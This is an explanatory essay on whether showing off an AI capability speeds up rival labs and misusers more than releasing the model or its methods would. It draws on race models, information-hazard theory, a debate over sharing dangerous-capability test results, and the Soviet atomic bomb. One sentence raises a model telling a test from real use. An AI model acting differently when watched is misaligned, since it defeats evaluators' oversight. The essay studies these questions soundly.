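# The argument that demonstrating an AI capability is more dangerous than releasing the model or its technical details

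## What the claim says and how it could be tested

In spring 2026 the AI company Anthropic published examples of what a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could do in computer security, but kept the model off general release and did not publish the method behind it. The question is what rivals and would-be misusers gained from learning only that someone had made such a system work.

People who work on AI safety and policy disagree about how much it helps others to know that a capability exists. Some think this knowledge is very valuable, perhaps more so than the technical details or the model itself, because rivals learn where to invest and criminals learn what to try. Others think the scarce things are know-how, computing power and access to a working model, none of which an announcement supplies. A third view is that public demonstrations do good on balance, since governments and the public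 can hardly prepare for a capability they have never seen.

A demonstration, or demo, is a public showing of what a system can do, whether by announcement, test results, video or a product that people can try. Technical details are the information needed to rebuild the system (the method, settings, code and training data). Model access is the ability to run the system, through a company's service or on one's own machines. Replication is another group building a system with much the same capability, and diffusion is the wider spread of a capability from its first developer to others.

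The slogan that demonstrating a capability is more dangerous than releasing it has no known author and is best treated as a label for a family of arguments. The closest published wording is in *What AI companies can do today to help* (2023), an essay on the blog Cold Takes by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was discussing companies that restrict their models so that nobody can use them to make pornography or misleading images. He wrote that, for the larger risks that worry him, the hype from seeing a demonstration "could be even more dangerous than direct harms".

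Karnofsky's claim is weaker than the slogan, because he compares demonstrations only with the harm people do by using a model and leaves out technical details. Elsewhere in the essay he says laboratories should produce fewer flashy demos and breakthrough papers, and he calls his view of hype a best guess. Other versions of the argument make different claims. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic promises only to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. EleutherAI, which builds open models, says in *Why Release a Large Language Model* that nearly all the damage from OpenAI's GPT-3 was done when its paper appeared, though a paper usually reveals some of the method along with the result.

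Even people who worry about hype may consider a release more harmful than a demo. In an online forum discussion of Anthropic's statement, one commenter ranked a developer's options from best to worst by how much each speeds up AI: building nothing, building in complete secrecy, building something that competitors learn about, generating hype with public demos, and combining hype with a public release.

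### The race claim and the misuse claim

The slogan combines two claims about different audiences. The race claim is that another developer sees the demonstration, moves staff and money towards matching the result, and matches it sooner than it otherwise would. The misuse claim is that demonstrations lead to harmful use because people with bad intentions learn of something worth attempting.

The race claim depends on a mechanism that Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues call "race dynamics" in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. Developers feel pressure to reach AI milestones first and to keep up with competitors, partly to attract press attention and investors. Under that pressure, they may spend less on safety research or launch too early. Wasil and colleagues imagine twenty major laboratories, all within three months of catching the leader. Each has reason to cut corners, and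 when one does, the others become more nervous. In 2023 OpenAI used the term "acceleration risk" for the closely related danger that a release worsens racing, spreads bad norms and brings forward very powerful systems.

*Openness makes the AI race worse* offers a direct rival to the race claim. In its deliberately simple model, building advanced AI requires a certain number of key ideas, followed by months or years of implementation. If the teams that find the ideas keep them private, the front-runner probably has a head start and can pause for safety work without losing its lead. If they publish, many teams start implementing at nearly the same time. In this model, publishing the ideas makes the race closer, while a demo that reveals none of them leaves the head start mostly intact, unless seeing the result is enough for others to guess the ideas.

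One claim can hold where the other fails. Suppose a company shows a model that proves difficult theorems and that cost a billion dollars to train. A few rich firms may respond at once, but a fraudster has to wait until somebody offers access. Now suppose a researcher shows on television that voice-cloning software already on sale can fool a bank's telephone staff. No AI company learns anything it can use, but a fraudster learns which trick to try. This risk was recognized by 2018, when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues) identified imitation of a chosen person's voice as a capability suited to criminal use.

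Evidence for the race claim doesn't automatically support the misuse claim. Brundage and colleagues leave races to the bottom on safety outside their scope, and Wasil and colleagues discuss misuse and race dynamics under separate headings. But if a demo sets off a race that eventually produces cheap copies, misusers benefit from the demo even if they never watched it.

### The disclosure ladder

Between total secrecy and giving everything away there are many stopping places. A rough ladder has six rungs:

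1. Existence of a result. Outsiders learn that someone has achieved something, from a one-line announcement or a leak.
2. Demonstration. They see how well the system works and on which tasks.
3. Outline of the method. They learn the general approach, without enough detail to follow it step by step.
4. Full details and code. They have what they need to rebuild the system, given the skill and the computing power.
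5. Model access. They can run the system through the developer's service, on the developer's terms.
6. Open weights. Anyone can download the model's learned parameters (the numbers that training sets), run the model privately and alter it.

Brundage and colleagues drew a simpler version of this in 2018. Their figure runs from a vague description of an achievement, through pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), to source code, trained models and tutorials. As openness increases, the skill needed to reproduce the capability falls. They add that computing requirements generally fall too, and that developers often stop between these stages. For example, a group may publish its code without the settings that make it work well, or describe a whole project except for one part of the data processing. The figure is schematic and contains no measurements. The researchers leave for future research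 whether anyone can estimate how much skill each kind of disclosure saves.

The figure shows how much skill someone already trying to reproduce a capability would need. Reproduction is hardest from a bare demonstration, so the figure would count against the slogan if it measured danger. But it doesn't show how many people try or how hard they try, which is where defenders of the slogan think the danger lies. The disagreement is about whether lack of willingness or lack of ability holds people back, and there's no reason to expect the same answer for a large AI company and a lone criminal.

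Which kind of disclosure helps most also depends on who receives it. A rival laboratory may learn more from training code than from using a finished product, while someone who wants to write fraudulent emails would get far more use from the product. A provider can also give access without revealing technical details. Brundage and colleagues discuss central access licensing, under which customers use a capability on the provider's computers and never see the code. What users can do with a model also depends on the harness, the ordinary software that gives it tools, splits up tasks and steers its work. Two groups with the same model and different harnesses may end up with quite different capabilities.

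Developers can also vary the audience and timing of what they share. Wasil and colleagues stress that sharing need not be all or nothing. Under what they call structured access, a company restricts what particular users may do with a model. Under staged release, it makes a system available to more people, or in stronger versions, over time. OpenAI used staged release for its 2019 language model GPT-2, which Toby Shevlane's Oxford dissertation uses as a case study. Wasil and colleagues also point out that a developer can later publish something it has withheld, but cannot take back what is already known. A company can close a service, but it cannot make rivals forget a demo or recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

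### What kind of hazard a demonstration is

The standard vocabulary for such risks comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards partly by the form in which the information is transmitted, and four of his categories are relevant to demonstrations.

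- A data hazard comes from specific data. The answer sheet to a school quiz is a small example: whoever holds it can cheat without understanding the subject.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without detailed instructions. A baker hears that the shop across the road is selling croissants baked in muffin tins, and a competent pastry cook can work out the rest.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something that was already known. The children have always known where the biscuits are, but a parent who announces at lunch that nobody may touch the tin on the top shelf has changed the odds.
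- A template hazard comes from offering a model to imitate. New employees who see their manager answering email at midnight may start doing the same, though nobody asked them to.

Technical details are mainly a data hazard. Bostrom discusses demonstrations under idea hazards, because merely showing that something is possible can make it likelier that someone will try to replicate it and succeed. He says the idea may be enough guidance if it reaches "a suitably prepared developer". A well-equipped AI laboratory fits that description much better than most criminals do, which makes the race claim initially more plausible than the misuse claim.

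Attention hazards fit the misuse claim. Bostrom argues that an adversary must search through a vast number of possible ways to do harm, and that discussing the most potent ones narrows the search. He adds that clumsy attempts at suppression can backfire, because an adversary may infer that a concealed idea is valuable. By that reasoning, a company that announces it is withholding a model because of the danger also advertises the danger. Template hazards are more relevant to races between laboratories. If one laboratory rushes a product to market and prospers, others may copy both the product and the rush to release it.

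Bostrom's paper catalogues these harms, but he explicitly sets aside how common or serious they are and how they compare with the benefits of information. His definition covers only true information, so it excludes a misleading demo with the failures edited out, even though a rival that believes the demo may still start racing.

### The counterfactual test

Deciding between the slogan and its critics requires estimating a disclosure's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. This means estimating how much sooner or more often someone acted, and whether the demonstration, the technical details or the model itself caused the change. For the race claim, the effect is naturally measured in the weeks or months by which a rival's system arrives early. For the misuse claim, one would count additional attempts and successes.

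In *Publication decisions for large language models*, Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had openly published GPT-3's training code, EleutherAI would have produced GPT-NeoX-20B two months sooner, with a 90% confidence interval of one to six months. For Meta's OPT-175B, he estimates a gain of two weeks, with an interval of one to six weeks. He attributes the difference to the gap in talent between the two groups. These are one researcher's judgements about what would have happened, and the intervals are wide, but they suggest that the same disclosure can save a weaker group several times as much time as a stronger one.

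Such answers are hard to get, partly because different kinds of disclosure usually happen together. Releasing a product such as ChatGPT demonstrates a capability and gives people access to it on the same day. Wasil and colleagues, drawing on Cottier, write that the release of GPT-3 probably sped up the spread of similar models by creating publicity, revealing algorithmic insights and contributing to open-source tools. If a rival then builds a similar model, we can't tell from its completion date which of these helped.

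Rivals may also have been moving toward the same capability before the announcement. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published Mythos examples with smaller, cheaper models that were already public. The announcement may therefore have revealed little, because anyone who looked could have found the capability. But Aisle did its work after Anthropic had shown what to look for, so we would also expect this result if the announcement created an attention hazard. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what Aisle, or someone with worse intentions, would have tried without the announcement.

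Funding and headlines are easy to count, but they measure excitement rather than capability, and they may not be what limits progress. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* accepts that progress in language-model agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, will raise investment in machine learning, but expects technical factors to matter more than the amount of money for whether the agents succeed. A surge of funding after a demo is therefore only weak evidence that rivals reached the capability sooner. A demo may also lead defenders or regulators to act sooner. Wasil and colleagues credit the release of Bing Chat, Microsoft's 2023 chatbot, with raising awareness of risks, a benefit that should be weighed against any help to rivals.

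No single kind of evidence avoids all these problems. Theory can show when a demonstration would matter more than a method, such as when many groups could build something but few believe it will work. Researchers must still check whether real laboratories are in that position. Historical precedents from nuclear weapons, biology and software security are useful because archives sometimes record why people acted, but building a bomb takes different resources from training a model. Case studies of AI releases address the question most directly and provide dates, budgets and participants' own accounts. However, each release happened only once, and companies have their own reasons for crediting or denying a competitor's influence.

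Experiments can isolate the effect of access by giving some participants a model and others none. They usually measure uplift, meaning how much better someone does at a task with an AI system than without it. These experiments do little to test the misuse claim, which is about what gives people the idea to attempt misuse, because the experimenter has already told everyone what to attempt. Records of actual misuse include people who chose for themselves what to attempt, but they are biased towards offenders who got caught and rarely include what the offender had watched beforehand.

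## Theory: when seeing a result matters more than knowing the method

Suppose a group is deciding whether to start a project. The attempt would cost C, success would be worth V to the group, and the group thinks the probability of success is p. If it can afford the attempt, it starts when p times V is greater than C.

A rich laboratory might doubt that a project will work. If V is 100, C is 30 and p is 0.2, the expected return is 20, which is less than the cost, so the laboratory waits. If a competitor then shows a working system and the laboratory raises p to 0.8, the expected return rises to 80 and the project starts. If the laboratory had instead found some of the competitor's technical details, with no evidence that they work, and these cut the cost to 24, the expected return would still be 20 and the laboratory would still wait.

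A small group might have the opposite problem. It is already confident, with p at 0.9, but has only 5 to spend. A demonstration would only confirm what it already believes, and even with the technical details it would still have to spend 24. But it can go ahead if somebody offers access to the finished model for 1.

Some rivals will start work without persuasion or help. A laboratory that puts p at 0.6 expects a return of 60 for a cost of 30, so it will have started before any demonstration. A demonstration may still lead it to work faster, perhaps by moving staff from other projects.

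In this model, demonstrations lead people to start if doubt was holding them back, while details and access do so for people who lacked the means. How far this supports the slogan depends on how many people are in each group and how strong the doubt is. The rich laboratory, for example, starts once p exceeds C/V, which is 0.3. If its p had started at 0.28 instead of 0.2, the cheaper method would have been enough to make it start.

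People also rarely receive the details without the demonstration, because working code proves to anyone who can run it that the system works. Publishing the code therefore raises p as well as lowering C. Since a full release has all the effects of a demo and more, nobody can defend the slogan as a comparison of total effects. Its defenders can still argue that most of the effect comes from showing a result that had been secret, and little from then publishing the details. In the example, that holds for the rich laboratory but not for the small group.

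### Fear of losing

The argument so far assumes that an actor loses nothing by staying out. In a competition it may lose a lot, and a demonstration can change the size of that loss as well as the value of the prize.

If most of the prize goes to whoever finishes first, a laboratory that sees a competitor's finished system may conclude that it's too late. If coming second is worth only 35, then even with p at 0.8 the expected return is 28, which doesn't cover the cost of 30, so the demonstration deters the laboratory. But if staying out would now cost it 20 because its customers would leave, success is worth 55 compared with doing nothing. The expected return is then 44, so the laboratory starts, even though it would prefer that the race had never begun.

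Bostrom gives a related reason for the leading country to hold back. It may be unable to keep its weapons secret once they are more than about one generation ahead of its enemy's. If so, introducing new generations faster doesn't extend its lead, and both countries get more destructive weapons sooner.

### What rivals know about each other

Fear of losing may also make developers less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster for everyone with probability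 0.3.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins and its AI works, the first team's payoff is 1 minus the "enmity", which runs from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 0, teams don't care who wins, and at 1, they think a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, and the leader's is 1.5 and the laggard's is 1.3. The leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.2 if it wants to be sure of winning. That gives it a score of 1.3, which the laggard could match only by dropping its own safety to zero and guaranteeing a disaster. If the leader were any more careful, the laggard could win with a low but nonzero safety level and still have some chance of a working AI. A capability gap of 0.2 therefore produces an 80% chance of disaster, while a gap of 1 or more lets the leader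 be completely safe.

When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams expect to win and can be careful, while weak teams take risks in the hope of beating someone stronger. The winner then takes large risks only if every team is weak. When μ is large, this happens less often than two teams having similar capabilities.

In a third case, teams don't even know their own capability. They all choose the same level of safety, because no team has reason to think it is ahead or behind.

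Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for the chance of disaster in each case. A few values show how much the answer moves around:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

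People usually cite the paper for the result in the top row, that the danger goes up as teams learn more. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. They also point out the exception in the middle row. When teams aren't very hostile and capability matters little compared with corner-cutting, making capabilities public is safer than leaving each team to guess at the others'.

The bottom row may matter more for demonstrations. In the hostile two-team race, going from private to public knowledge adds 9 percentage points of risk, and adding three more teams to the public version adds another 25. If a demonstration attracts new competitors, as it did with the doubtful laboratory, then by these formulas the newcomers add more risk than anything the existing teams learn about each other. This probably overstates the newcomers' effect, since late entrants in the formulas are as strong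 on average as the teams already racing.

Armstrong and colleagues think AI researchers were close to not knowing their own capability at the time of writing. Organizations knew what staff and money they had, but they didn't know how hard AI was or which route would lead there, so they couldn't tell how much their resources would help. A demonstration that one route works would reduce that ignorance. In the hostile two-team race, learning their own capability raises the risk more than any other information the teams could gain, from zero to at least a third.

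### When a small lead decides the race

In that model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes the outcome depend partly on luck, which changes the result.

Their players are two states competing to build something like a powerful AI system or a biological weapon. As before, chance sets each state's capability, each state chooses a level of safety, and performance is capability minus safety. The payoffs are the same too. But a state with performance k₁ now beats a state with performance k₂ with probability

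exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

The number m is the race's "decisiveness". When m is 0, each state has an equal chance of winning whatever it does. As m grows, the better performer becomes more likely to win, and when m is infinite, the model is the same as the earlier one. Suppose a state gives up a tenth of full safety and gets a lead of 0.1 in performance. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% if m is 2, 65% if m is 6, and 88% if m is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers are searching a wide range of ideas for one that works, and high when the new technology is a further version of an existing one.

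They compare the same three conditions. States may know nothing about capabilities, or only their own, or both.

Public knowledge has two opposing effects. States that find they are far apart compete less, because the laggard can see that cutting corners won't help it win. States that find they are close may cut corners drastically. Decisiveness (m) determines how bad this second effect gets. If two states are equally capable and know it, their safety level works out to 2 divided by the product of m and the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, they are completely safe when m is 2. When m is 6, their safety level falls to 0.37, which means a 63% chance of disaster. When m is 20, the chance is 89%.

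When knowledge is private, the danger comes mostly from weak states, which suspect they are behind and gamble. Some would give up if they knew how far behind they were. This danger also shrinks as races become less decisive, but more slowly.

On average across all pairs of states that might meet, private knowledge is riskier than public knowledge when decisiveness is low and less risky when it is high. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, the switch comes at about m = 6. Ignorance of all capabilities, including one's own, is never more dangerous than private knowledge.

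In a plain-language summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager write that there is no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive. But "highly decisive" here includes m = 6, where a state with a lead of 0.1 still loses about 35% of the time, and many real competitions are at least that predictable. The units are arbitrary, and Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is hard to quantify, so there is no good way to tell whether AI development is decisive enough to create a hazard. It probably is if progress comes mainly from spending more on a known method, and probably isn't if the next advance needs a new idea.

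### Whether the race models fit a demonstration

Both models give the chance that the winner causes a disaster, but not when someone wins. They are therefore relevant to the part of the race claim about cutting back on safety, but they don't show whether a demo makes rivals' systems arrive sooner.

A demo also falls well short of the "public knowledge" in the theoretical models, where both sides learn the truth about each other at once. When a company demonstrates an AI model, its rivals learn something about the company, but it learns nothing about them. The company also chooses what to show.

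Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War missile race. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States responded by building faster. When it learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues classify this as a private-knowledge race because the Soviet leadership never backed up its claim, and they think credible information might have prevented the race.

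Their example of a dangerous public race is the launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in October 1957. President Eisenhower had not been treating the American satellite programme as urgent. After Sputnik he gave it priority, and the first American satellite went up less than four months later. This fits the race claim, although Sputnik sped up an existing American project rather than starting one.

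These two cases are weak tests. They involve the same two governments in the same month, yet one counts as private and the other as public, and one could easily describe the missile race as a response to Sputnik. They do suggest that an unproven boast can set off a race as well as a real demonstration can, which is a problem for the view that hype is harmless because it contains no information.

The models also hold fixed some things that a demonstration is likely to change. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they take entry and budgets as given, and suggest that future work let states choose whether to enter. The p, V and C example is about this choice, and influencing it is the most obvious way for a demonstration to do harm.

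Emery-Xu and colleagues also take decisiveness as given. But a state's beliefs about decisiveness depend on how certain it is that the technology will work, and a successful demonstration changes that certainty. In their account, the wartime race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as scientists grew surer that a bomb was possible. A demonstration early in a technology's life might therefore show rivals where they stand, which is fairly harmless while the path is uncertain, but also make the path look more certain, which makes that knowledge harmful. Emery-Xu and colleagues come close to this argument when they warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress may raise the risk unnecessarily.

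The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which probably makes AI development look safer than it is. In an extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness count as well, since laggards also run tests. Each state then bears less of the harm from its own risks, so it takes more of them. If the winner's and loser's carelessness count equally and the enmity is 0.9, safety in the no-knowledge case falls to as little as 55% of its level in the basic model. This version seems closer to reality, since several AI companies run and sell powerful models at the same time.

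In support of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that leading AI laboratories regularly publish capability results and still invest significantly in safety research. The earlier model predicts that close rivals who can see each other will cut safety to almost nothing. But the laboratories might behave this way because they aren't very hostile to each other, or because the race isn't decisive yet, in which case this might not last. Emery-Xu and colleagues advise readers not to change their minds much because of any one model, including theirs.

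### Attackers and defenders

Misuse needs a different theory, because people who might misuse a system aren't trying to finish first. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more.

Shevlane and Dafoe start with counterfactual possession, meaning that an attacker would have got the knowledge even without the publication, either by discovering it independently or by learning it from other attackers. The more likely this is, the less difference publishing makes. Another research group might also publish the same thing soon, but Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore that possibility, since every group could use it as an excuse to publish. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

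That's sensible advice for setting a norm, but it gives the wrong answer about how much a particular demo changed. If five companies are about to show the same ability, the first demo changes little, even if it would have been better for none of them to show it.

An attacker must also be able to use the knowledge, and some won't read or understand a research paper. Some publications contain everything needed for an attack, while others are useful only to someone prepared to invest a lot more. Defensive work also sometimes helps attackers, for instance when a published detection system shows them what to avoid.

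Shevlane and Dafoe call the combination of these conditions a "Goldilocks zone", where the people who gain most from a publication are capable enough to apply it but couldn't have discovered it themselves. The zone varies between parts of a release. A strong scientific insight matters most to very capable people. Code matters more to less capable ones, because experts can rebuild it from the paper. The trained model matters most to people who can't pay for the training. Shevlane and Dafoe based these zones on reasoning, not measurement.

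They don't treat a bare demonstration separately, but its zone isn't hard to work out. A demonstration leaves nearly all the work to the viewer, so it can only help people who could do that work but wouldn't have thought of trying. As with idea hazards, this description fits AI laboratories better than most criminals.

A publication can help defenders by suggesting solutions or raising the alarm, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that raising the alarm helps little if the danger was already obvious. The same should hold for attackers. If there's only one obvious way to misuse something, a demonstration of it is unlikely to be news to them either. The demonstrations to worry about are those that reveal a use few people had thought of and that has no cheap defence.

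Often there is no easy defence. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys. The only simple and complete fix was to replace the master-key system in each building. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse will often be like this, because it exploits social habits that people have good reasons to keep. For example, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and a software update can't stop people from recognizing each other by voice. A detector might help, but using it could mean monitoring calls and flagging innocent ones.

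The defenders may also need the publication less, because they are sometimes large technology companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and are more likely than most attackers to have found the result on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

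They call their analysis preliminary, and it leaves out the other benefits of open science and wider effects such as military instability. It also has a gap on the misuse claim, because it covers what attackers know and can do but barely addresses what makes them want to try. An attention hazard affects which target attackers choose, and a demo watched by millions could have that effect while scoring very low on everything in the framework.

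### Christiano's case for sharing

Paul Christiano, who headed the Alignment Research Center, argued in 2023 that people worried about AI risk were too reluctant to share what AI systems can do. The centre had a team that tested models for dangerous abilities, and it had asked him for his views. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* supports publishing test tasks, results, and discussions of what language-model agents do well and badly. Christiano would even publish small improvements to an agent's design when testers can't easily separate them from the results.

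Christiano accepts that sharing information about AI capabilities will bring in money and speed up research, but he thinks most of the danger over the next few years comes from people being taken by surprise. Developers who underestimate their systems will spend too little on security, or may wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments react to abilities they know about. He believes realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. As a "wild guess", he puts the benefits of sharing at five to ten times the harm from acceleration.

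The guess depends on who learns something new. According to Christiano, the people pushing hardest for progress learn the least from published results, because they already work with the models every day and have a good feel for them. They are also running short of computing power and trained scientists, which more enthusiasm can't supply quickly. Regulators and the general public know much less to begin with. In terms of the earlier example, he thinks the big laboratories already have a high p and the doubters are mostly people who might act on safety.

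Christiano also argues that some of the lost time comes back. If few people are working on agents, easy improvements pile up, and developers will make them all at once when investment arrives. Making those improvements now leaves fewer for later. He guesses that speeding up progress by one day through better agents gives back half a day in the future, though he finds anything from zero to 0.9 reasonable. He thinks a day when AI is very powerful is worth at least two days now, since researchers will have more dangerous systems to study and politicians will be paying attention. Half a day at double value is worth one day, so the gain roughly offsets the loss. If only a quarter of a day came back, later days would have to be worth four times as much as days now to offset it.

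This can't be true of AI progress in general. Christiano says in a footnote that speeding up everything by a day brings powerful AI a day closer, with no later slowdown to offset it. He expects faster progress in neglected areas and software to slow later progress somewhat, and more and better computing hardware to do the opposite. So if a spectacular demo leads investors to pay for new chip factories, his reasoning counts against the demo.

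One reader disputed the break-even argument directly, replying that people who work on agents today learn how to build them and will use that skill when stronger models arrive, so speeding up now could also mean going faster later. Christiano had heard this objection before and thinks both theory and the previous ten years of AI are evidence against it, but he says the question isn't completely straightforward and doesn't try to settle it. Another reader pointed out that the break-even argument requires the next jump in capabilities to be survivable, since time regained after a catastrophe is no use to anyone.

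The longest exchange was about a separate part of the essay, where Christiano says that language-model agents are an unusually safe kind of AI because they work in steps that people can follow. A critic replied that the fastest way to build agents would be to train them end to end on complicated tasks, which would make their reasoning hard to read. The critic still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall. Christiano answered that either of two separate reasons was enough to be comfortable with sharing.

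Another commenter thought the main question was what people would have tried anyway. If somebody is about to build a reckless agent, it seems clearly good to test a similar one first under controlled conditions. Building a better one than anyone would have tried is harder to defend. This view fits the p, V and C example and means the answer could differ between published results.

One commenter also worried that laboratories might race to get the best score on a test of dangerous abilities, to prove that they had the most capable model. The commenter suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all the models, so that the public would learn what AI can do without learning which company was ahead. A member of the testing team replied that their report gave only the number of agents that had completed each task, which makes models harder to compare. In terms of the race models,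 reporting results this way shows everyone what is possible while keeping rivals' positions at least partly private. It wouldn't help with a laboratory that had held back because it doubted the capability was possible.

Many others working on AI risk seem to have shared Christiano's view. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy put a similar question to 47 fairly senior people working on the most extreme AI risks, before her team launched the calls for research described by Cotra (2023) in *Two New Requests for Proposals*. She wanted to fund better measurements of what language models can do in the real world, and told them she expected this to bring superhuman AI closer. Of the 30 who answered, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea, although 11 said their first instinct was to feel torn. Cotra chose whom to ask, the survey wasn't anonymous, and she has influence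 over funding in the field. She also disclosed that she is married to Christiano. The result is decent evidence that his view wasn't unusual, but weaker evidence that it was right.

One of the respondents who had no idea doubted that better understanding would lead to anything. The respondent argued that nobody had a workable plan for what to do if dangerous capabilities were found, and that tests that missed the real problems could make people feel safer than they were. This objection is central to Christiano's argument because the five-to-tenfold benefit only appears if somebody acts on the information. It is also unclear how much of the argument applies to a company's own demonstrations. Christiano was defending careful measurements of what systems can and can't do, but a launch video usually shows only successes, so it may attract the same investment while giving regulators a less accurate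 picture of the system.

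## Precedents from nuclear weapons, biology and software security

People who want AI developers to be careful about what they show often bring up the atomic bomb. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) repeat a saying, taken from the philosopher Toby Ord, that the most valuable secret about the bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. They conclude that developers should be cautious about sharing the results of tests for dangerous abilities, because the results could prompt investment in new weapons or cyberattacks. The paper also recommends demonstrating worrying abilities to policymakers and the public. Paul Christiano, one of its 21 authors, argued that year for sharing more results from tests for dangerous abilities.

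### What the Soviet Union knew before Hiroshima

Henry DeWolf Smyth, the physicist who wrote the US government's official account of the bomb project, held a view close to this argument. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), he explained that scientists everywhere had known the basic principles before the American project began, but not whether anyone could turn them into a practical weapon. Hiroshima showed that this was possible, which Smyth called "the great disclosure". He thought other countries had probably gained less from American publications or from spying than from knowing the principles and being certain of success.

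Smyth was defending his own report against the charge that it had revealed too much, and he admitted that nobody could really estimate these effects. He also grouped certainty with the basic principles, which were technical knowledge that physicists had openly published.

Soviet physicists were interested in a bomb well before Hiroshima. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarizing a book by the historian David Holloway, they learned from a 1940 *New York Times* article how far American and German research had advanced. But two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had been writing papers on chain reactions since 1939, as Holloway describes in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). A published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain, helped them calculate that a bomb would need kilograms of material rather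 than tons. Peierls and a colleague used it to reach the same conclusion, which started the British project. Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish the paper.

In autumn 1941 a spy sent Moscow a secret British report concluding that an atomic bomb was possible and would take two or three years to build. The Soviet government did nothing. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, after hearing about German work on a bomb. Igor Kurchatov, who soon took charge of it, read the British report and told the government that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. Later Klaus Fuchs, a physicist spying at the American laboratory in Los Alamos, supplied data on plutonium and a detailed description of the bomb that the United States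 dropped on Nagasaki.

Even with all this information, the project stayed small. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked for only about 400 more people for the main laboratory. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved in some way, most of them in mining and construction.

This supports the race claim better than it supports the saying. Stalin already had good evidence that a bomb was possible, including reports from Soviet agents that the Americans were planning a test in July. Holloway thinks the bombing still shocked him, because the weapon was more destructive than Soviet leaders had expected and he believed the Americans would use it to put pressure on him. In the start-or-wait model, Hiroshima probably changed the value of having a bomb, and the danger of going without one, more than it changed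 p. An AI demonstration can also make rivals afraid of being left behind, but it rarely involves destruction like Hiroshima's.

The timing makes it hard to isolate the effect of the bombing. The US government released Smyth's report on 12 August, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Secrecy Unveiled* (2014), eight days before Stalin's decree. Three Soviet officials also recalled that when President Truman privately told Stalin about a powerful new weapon in July, Stalin said the Soviet project would have to speed up.

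Germany may fit the saying better. It had capable physicists, but its government decided during the war not to attempt a bomb. When captured German scientists heard about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist among them, at first refused to believe it. Perhaps an earlier demonstration would have led Germany to try. But Holloway also mentions that Heisenberg may not have been eager to build a bomb and that the scientific community was divided, so doubt may not have been the only obstacle.

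### Why the Soviet bomb still took four years

In August 1945 the Soviet government didn't know where it would get enough uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had secured 97% of the world's known supply, according to the historian Michael Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. A Soviet team searching Germany found 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, estimated saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. That reactor started in December 1946. Problems then shut down the first plutonium production reactor for a year. Kurchatov had promised a bomb in 1947, but the first test took place in August 1949. Highly enriched uranium, the other bomb material, wasn't available until 1951.

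Gordin agrees that industry and uranium held the project back more than physics did. He also points out that no country has built a bomb faster than the United States, which took three and a half years. Every later country knew that a bomb was possible, and some also had stolen or published information. If doubt about whether a bomb could be built had been the main obstacle, at least one of them would probably have been quicker, though most had less money and were in less of a hurry.

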